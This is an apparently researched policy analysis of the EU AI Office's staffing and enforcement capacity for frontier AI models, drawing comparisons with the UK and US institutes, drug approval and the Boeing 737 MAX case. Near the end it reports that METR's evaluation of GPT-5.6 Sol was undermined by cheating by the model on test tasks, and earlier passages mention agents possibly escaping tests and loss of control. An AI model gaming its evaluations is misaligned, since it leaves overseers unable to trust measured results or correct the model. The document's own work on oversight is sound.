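The evidence that the Office **lacked skill** is thin and mixed. In her October interview, Virkkunen said that models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to assess, and that assessing them took great expertise and enough time. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that the Office needed "far more people and technical expertise". A shortage of specialists could explain why the analysis of the August replies took so long, but so, equally, could the length of the ten replies, careful lawyers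 and a team of 38 that also had other work.

However, the Office did ask relevant questions in August. If Euronews is right, its staff also read the companies' voluntary documents closely enough to judge them inadequate. That is a modest test of skill, because noticing an omission is easier than finding the flaw in a detailed evaluation. The public evidence doesn't show what the companies' Model Reports contained, whether any of them warned that agents might escape from tests, or how the staff read them. It would look the same whether the staff failed to understand a clear warning or never received one.

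**Political caution** is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. The US government had objected loudly to the EU's digital rules. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The Commission also says it prefers dialogue, and it was reluctant even to name the companies it had written to.

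Yet it did fine Google, and it used its AI powers within about three weeks of getting them. In September a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). No public document or named official attributes any delay to pressure from Washington, and the possible delay from December to January could just as well be due to lawyers wanting a stronger case.

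Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years. That period ends at the beginning of February 2027 at the latest, so Commission proceedings in either month would still fall within it.

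## How much capacity would be enough?

The two AI Office units that supervise general-purpose models had a total of 72 people in July 2026. How many people the Office needs depends on whether it only reads Model Reports, also tests models, or keeps its own staff inside the laboratories. Other public bodies already judge technical evidence from companies, and their experience gives a rough idea of what each job takes.

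### Government institutes that test by agreement

Critics most often compare the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute. The Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. By mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff. The Office's AI Safety unit has 38 staff, at least 20 of them technical.

The institute receives £66 million a year (about €76 million) and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Office's tender for outside testing is worth €9 million in total. The British sum also covers salaries and research, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm recommends that Germany copy the institute's freedom to pay above civil service rates and to hire foreigners. He thinks pay, a clear mission and fast hiring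 matter most for attracting experts into government.

But the institute doesn't enforce any law. It tests models with the companies' agreement, and it can choose which questions to study. The Office has to deal with every provider the Act covers, including uncooperative ones, and make decisions that courts would uphold, so it needs lawyers and case handlers that the institute can do without. However, the Office doesn't need to repeat the research into making AI safer that makes up much of the institute's work. A European body of the same size would therefore have a different mix of staff.

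The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works by agreement with companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central. A draft bill in Congress would give it $100 million a year (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

### The Digital Services Act team

A closer comparison is the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It works in the same department as the Office and under the same staff rules. Henna Virkkunen promised that the team would have 200 people by the end of 2025. The team also gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which opened in Seville in 2023 with a planned staff of about 30. ECAT is part of the Joint Research Centre, and its specialists study how platforms'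 algorithms determine what people see.

The largest platforms and search engines pay an annual fee for this supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok, but only because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. The AI Act has no such fee, so the AI Office must compete for money with everything else in the EU budget.

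The DSA team opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, only four months after its rules began to apply to the largest platforms, but the first fine, €120 million for X, took another two years. Christoph argues that the early cases still had an effect, because platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality saw that the Commission would use its powers. He also notes that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience enforcing competition law.

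The comparison is weakest on how evidence is gathered. Anyone with an account can see much of what a platform does, so ECAT can set up test profiles and record what the algorithm recommends to them. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a virus takes specialists, long tests and often the company's cooperation, so the Office would probably need more technical staff per company than the DSA team does.

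### Drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial data for each patient, as well as the averages. The FDA's statisticians rerun the company's analysis and then try others. For example, they might count patients who dropped out as failures and check whether the drug still appears to work. Inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trial and compare their records with what the company submitted.

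The FDA aims to review a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months, or six for a priority review, counting from 60 days after the application arrives. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Companies have paid fees towards this work since 1992. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees cover roughly two thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. Thousands of people work in its drug centre.

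The Office could do the same kind of reanalysis without being as large. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, a model scored 45%, 64% or 75% depending on how the company counted refusals. The Office could request the result for each question, and a reviewer could then work out all three figures in an afternoon. Even the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs, has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses, and it began a pilot project with patient-level data only in 2022.

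A ten-month review wouldn't currently work for AI models, because the company might have replaced the model before the review ended. Drug reviewers also have better evidence, because a trial directly measures whether patients get better, while no one can ethically run a trial of whether a model helps terrorists. And the FDA can take its time because the drug stays off the market during the review, whereas the AI Office may get its evidence on the day the model is released.

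### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the manufacturer's staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

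In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none told the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

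An international panel of aviation regulators had already reviewed the certification in 2019. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but separate groups at the FAA received the information in fragments, so they had trouble seeing the combined effect of the changes. The FAA's office for Boeing had roughly 45 people to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on certification.

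With more staff, the FAA could have pieced the fragments together. It might still not have found the simulator result, which Boeing's employees kept to themselves, and it would have had the same managers. The AI Office could face the first two of these problems if a company changed a model after testing it, or if employees who saw a bad result didn't pass it on. Access to raw test records and the Office's whistleblower tool could both help it learn of results that employees don't report.

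The comparison makes the AI Office look both better and worse. It hasn't delegated official authority to companies' employees, so it has no representatives with that conflict of interest. But an aircraft needs the FAA's certificate before it can carry passengers, and a model needs no equivalent certificate. Aviation regulators also know from decades of accidents which faults are dangerous. After a crash, they can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, whereas investigators might never find out that a model had helped someone plan an attack.

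### The staffing targets

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called for more than 200 staff in the two core units by the end of 2025 (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). He argued that the Office needs expertise on every systemic risk, the market and the law, and has to keep up with the technology. He pointed out that the UK institute already had over 150 people without a law to enforce, and that the Commission was promising 200 for the DSA. In December 2023, the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the AI Act, which he considered too few even then.

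Seven months after Voss's deadline, the two units had a little over a third of the staff he wanted. He based his staffing target on a comparison with other bodies, not on the number of models or reports. The target reflects how much importance he thinks the Commission should give to AI, but it doesn't account for how long it takes to check a biology test.

The think tank Pour Demain set a lower target with more time to reach it. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the coming enforcement work, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the 72 people in the two core units are the right starting point, the Office would have to grow by about 22% a year for four years. The 38 posts proposed for 2027 would put it ahead of that schedule, provided the EU's budget includes them and the Office can fill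 them.

SaferAI's proposal takes the Office's current staffing as given and would have it concentrate on the few most capable developers. Chloé Touzet told Soares that the Office shouldn't wait for a major incident, and suggested cyber risk as a possible starting point. But she warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no "warning shot" has made them visible. So the Office would cover fewer companies but still address all the main risks.

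### How many people would the work take?

The table below gives a rough count of the tasks to help compare these proposals. It assumes that each provider produces four new reports or full updates a year, the middle case in the earlier workload estimate. It allows about 70 person-days to read each one properly and 210 for a serious evaluation by the Office. The allowance for incidents and requests is a guess. Each specialist has 165 days a year for this work, after training, recruitment and other duties.

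| Work in one year | Five providers | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 20 or 40 reports | 1,400 person-days | 2,800 person-days |
| One evaluation of each provider's best model | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| Incidents, requests and follow-up, at 150 person-days per provider | 750 | 1,500 |
| Total | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Technical staff needed | 19 | 39 |

If about 25 of the AI Safety unit's staff are technical, they could do all of this for five providers but not for ten. They could also monitor the other five by spending 20 days reading each of their reports and 50 days on follow-up for each company. This would take another 650 person-days, or four people, bringing the total to 23. SaferAI's proposal therefore looks feasible with the present staff, if they can spend most of their time on frontier models.

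Full coverage of ten providers would take 14 more technical staff. The 38 posts proposed for 2027 would be enough if at least 14 went to technical staff and the Office didn't assign them to its new duties for chatbots and online platforms instead.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If each report took twice as long to read, the ten-provider total would rise from 39 to 56. The figures are also annual averages, and three full readings in the same fortnight would occupy 21 people full-time. The Office therefore needs some spare capacity, which may look like overstaffing in a quiet month.

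### Hungary's safety teams

Hungary would go further. In October 2026 it circulated an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the plan at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The experts would be involved while companies were still developing and testing their models. They could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a model they judged dangerous.

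Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relays a Politico report, adds that the evaluators would be independent, vetted in advance and security-cleared. Hungary also wants a network of national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model. Finland and Estonia have asked more generally for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models.

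Like other forms of embedded evaluation, the plan would give the Office earlier warning than a Model Report can. Tanács argues that companies' voluntary promises aren't enough, so governments must turn such arrangements into rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes, but a company can narrow or withdraw such a promise.

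The Office could perhaps already place a team in a company for one investigation, because the Commission's rules on evaluations let it demand the kind of internal access that employees have. A permanent team with the power to halt development would almost certainly need a new law, since lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers models in testing. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, and the US government might object to letting European officials stop an American company's research.

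If each of five laboratories had a permanent team of six, the size of the team that Apollo Research has assigned to OpenAI, the plan would need 30 specialists. With the 39 in the table, the total would be 69, nearly three times the number the Office probably has now. If the two units also kept their roughly 47 lawyers, policy officers and administrators, they would have about 116 people. Pour Demain's 160 would cover that with room for growth, and Voss's 200 would leave more than 80 posts for supervising more companies or handling harder evaluations.

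Teams that spend years in one company may also come to share its views, a risk illustrated by the FAA, whose staff included people who knew Boeing very well. The Office would therefore have to rotate its teams, which takes time and loses knowledge.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published a similar plan. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators, possibly along the lines of bank supervision, and to let the authorities block a model, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). He also suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company uses a much more capable model to develop AI further. The serious evaluation sketched earlier would take 11 weeks (77 days), so the Office could finish it within 90 days but not within 60, unless it got access sooner. A compulsory waiting period would do more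 to help the Office act on its findings than saving the same number of weeks with extra staff, because the decision would still be open when the results came in.

### Is the money a real obstacle?

The additional staff would cost little by the standards of the industry, or even of government. If each new employee cost €150,000 a year, including office space and equipment, growing from 72 people to 160 would cost about €13 million a year, and growing to 200 would cost about €19 million, roughly a quarter of the UK institute's annual budget. The difficulty is political, because every new post at the Commission competes with others, and member states and the Parliament decide on the budget together.

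A fee would avoid much of that competition. If ten providers split the cost of the larger expansion, each would pay €1.9 million, less than half the cost of a single drug application in the US. The Commission would need a change in the law to charge a fee. It shouldn't simply copy the DSA's formula, which is based on net income, because a company that makes a loss would pay nothing, however capable its models are. A fee based on training compute or on revenue in the EU would fit better. A regulator that depends on fees may start to treat the companies as customers, but the Commission could limit that risk by fixing the amount in advance and collecting it whatever the Office decides.

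### Would the people exist?

A larger budget would solve only part of the hiring problem. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, on the grounds that governments can't carry out its other proposals without them. Higher pay would help recruit people who already want the job but can't justify the loss of income. It wouldn't help recruit British or American researchers whom the nationality rule excludes. Hiring them would require changing the rule, which takes political will but no extra money.

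The Office recruited 27 technology specialists in 2024, so hiring 14 more in a year looks realistic. Hiring the 44 more that Hungary's teams would require on top of full coverage would be much harder. Other governments are looking for the same people. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Germany among the countries that have set up their own institutes, and a German institute that followed Grimm's advice could outbid Brussels for German engineers. If the Office lowered its standards to fill posts quickly, the extra staff might not help it understand the reports any better.

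### Doesn't this duplicate the British and American work?

CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping and confusing evaluations if every government develops its own standards. This is partly right, because three governments that run the same cyber test on the same model waste the company's time and that of scarce specialists. The EU belongs to an international network of institutes that is working on shared methods, so it could accept another member's result when the test and the model version match its needs.

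The Office can't rely entirely on others. The UK institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release, and a government that tests a model under an agreement with the company may have promised not to share what it finds. The Office also needs its own evidence if it wants to restrict a model or defend a fine in court. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it receives Model Reports, and it can't simply pass confidential ones to them for a second opinion.

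It would make sense for the Office to reuse foreign results on cyberattacks, where several institutes are active, and spend more of its own effort on risks that others cover less. An obvious example is whether a model can manipulate voters in Polish or Greek, which institutes outside the EU have little reason to test.

### Why not a small team of experts?

The best argument against a large Office is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A few excellent staff who know those companies well might notice more than a hundred average staff would. Contractors can supply much of what else the Office needs, including threat models and tests.

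The workload depends only partly on the number of companies. Even to supervise one provider, the Office needs all eight kinds of expertise compared earlier, from biological risk to the security of model weights. With three people in each field, or 24 in total, someone could still read the report if one colleague were on leave and another had a conflict of interest. Some people cover two fields, so 20 might be enough. With fewer than 20, a single resignation could leave the Office unable to judge one of the four compulsory risks.

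The advocates of a small team are therefore roughly right that the present number of technical staff is enough, as long as the Office limits itself to about five companies and the staff cover the right fields. But the Office still needs more people, because the same team couldn't also test ten providers' models or work inside their laboratories.

### What money can't buy

More money would pay for posts, better salaries and computing, but it would have much less effect on access to models. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* notes that frontier development is concentrated overseas and that weaker models are an imperfect substitute. Even with an excellent laboratory in Brussels, the Office could still have to wait for an American company, or the American government, to let it test a frontier model. However, the UK institute's early tests of Mythos suggest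 that a good team makes access more likely.

More funding would also improve measurement only slowly. METR had skilled staff and OpenAI's cooperation when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still couldn't get a reliable time horizon. Ten more testers using the same tasks would have faced the same cheating by the model. The Commission should pay researchers to develop better tests, but it can't know when they will succeed. Until then, the Office will sometimes have to make decisions based on evidence its own experts consider weak.

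The Office also has to be willing to act on what its staff find. The FAA's engineers raised objections and their managers overruled them. At the AI Office, a reviewer's warning has to pass through the head of unit and the head of the Office before it reaches the Commission's political leadership, and more reviewers wouldn't shorten that path. As an inexpensive safeguard, the Office could record every technical objection in writing, with the name of anyone who overrules it and their reason. The Scientific Panel could then read the record when deciding whether to issue an alert.
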